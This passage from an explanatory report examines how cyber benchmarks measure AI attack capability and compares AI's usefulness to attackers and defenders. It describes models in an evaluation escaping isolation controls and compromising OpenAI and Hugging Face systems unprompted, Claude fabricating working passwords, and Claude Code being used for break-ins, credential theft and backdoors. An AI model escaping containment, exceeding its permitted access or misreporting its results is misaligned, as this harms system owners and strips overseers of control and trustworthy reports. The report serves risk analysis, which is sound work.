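By this reasoning, a benchmark score of 1% isn't reassuring if there are many poorly defended targets. Zhuo and colleagues particularly worry about small and neglected systems, which attackers used to ignore because a tailored attack took too much work. For example, a skilled intruder would once have had little reason to spend a week on thirty people's laptops at the surveyors' firm.

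But cheap attempts help an attacker only if some of them can succeed. If an AI always loses its access before the valuable files appear, ten thousand attempts will produce nothing, and an exploitation benchmark can't reveal this failure. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. Once a security company has seen the fake invoice at one firm, it can block that invoice at all its other customers.

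The argument applies better to ordinary crime than to attacks on hardened critical systems, which are few and often closely watched. It is therefore a good reason to take the High threshold's concern with scale seriously, but a weaker reason to expect the single catastrophic attacks that the Critical threshold is mainly about.

Zhuo and colleagues also argue that unreliability won't necessarily keep criminals from using AI, because early kits for sending phishing emails were unreliable too yet still made money, and because automating only part of an attack can be enough. The history gives this some support, but a criminal who fears arrest may care more about whether a mistake gets noticed than about what it costs in model fees.

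### What attackers have delegated to AI

Documented attacks show which stages attackers give to AI. The main early case is in Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them.

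Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude examined the targets' systems, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, created backdoors, and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting working passwords that it had made up.

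The backdoors and password theft were post-exploitation work, which few benchmarks tested thoroughly at the time. A risk estimate based mostly on exploitation scores would have missed much of what the group used Claude for. The case also supports the objection that people can fill a model's gaps by hand, since a capable group supplied the planning and organisation that the model lacked.

The attempts that Google DeepMind's researchers analysed were more modest. People asked AI to research targets and known vulnerabilities, write more persuasive emails, add encryption to malware, and install an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing. One C2 example was writing code to read a Windows machine's event log remotely. AI mostly answered questions and wrote pieces of code, as it did in the LameHug malware. These cases show AI use at every stage of the kill chain, but not that AI could manage any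 stage alone.

In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack either. The agents were working on ExploitGym tasks but went well beyond exploiting the supplied flaws, so their ExploitGym scores alone would have been a poor guide to the danger of running the test.

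Records like these have their own bias, because AI companies can see how people use their models but not what an attacker does with a downloaded model on a private computer. Anthropic and Google may therefore see too little of the work that attackers most want to hide.

### Comparing attack and defence

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI believes there is a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more, partly because current defensive tools look for flaws without predicting how someone would exploit them. Benchmarks can't settle the question while they leave so much of the defenders' work untested.

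GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while scores in tests of repair and incident investigation are much lower. This gap doesn't show that attackers are ahead, because the tests differ in difficulty, many of the defensive results come from older models, and there is no common scale for them. Averaging the available scores would also leave out defensive work that has no test.

The missing tests bias the comparison between attackers and defenders in both directions. Most attack tests have no defenders, and few tests measure how well AI detects and stops an intruder, so the comparison tends to favour attackers. But leaving out the work of installing fixes makes defenders look better than they are.

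Suppose a software maker publishes a fix, and attackers study it to find the flaw. A hospital takes 60 days to install the fix, and attackers take 30 days to write an exploit, so the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI lets attackers write the exploit in one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days. AI might also have let the maker write the fix in a day instead of two weeks. A repair benchmark would show that as a large gain for defence, but the hospital would still be exposed for 59 days.

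The same ability can also help either attackers or defenders. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. These results would be alarming if an attacker had obtained them. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed fixes, and Mozilla has begun repairing Firefox. How much this helps defenders depends on how quickly users install the updates.

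A model's usefulness also depends on the user's level of access. With its normal safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests in OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A hospital outside the programme and a criminal with a less capable model that never refuses may therefore be much closer in practical capability than their models' unrestricted scores suggest.
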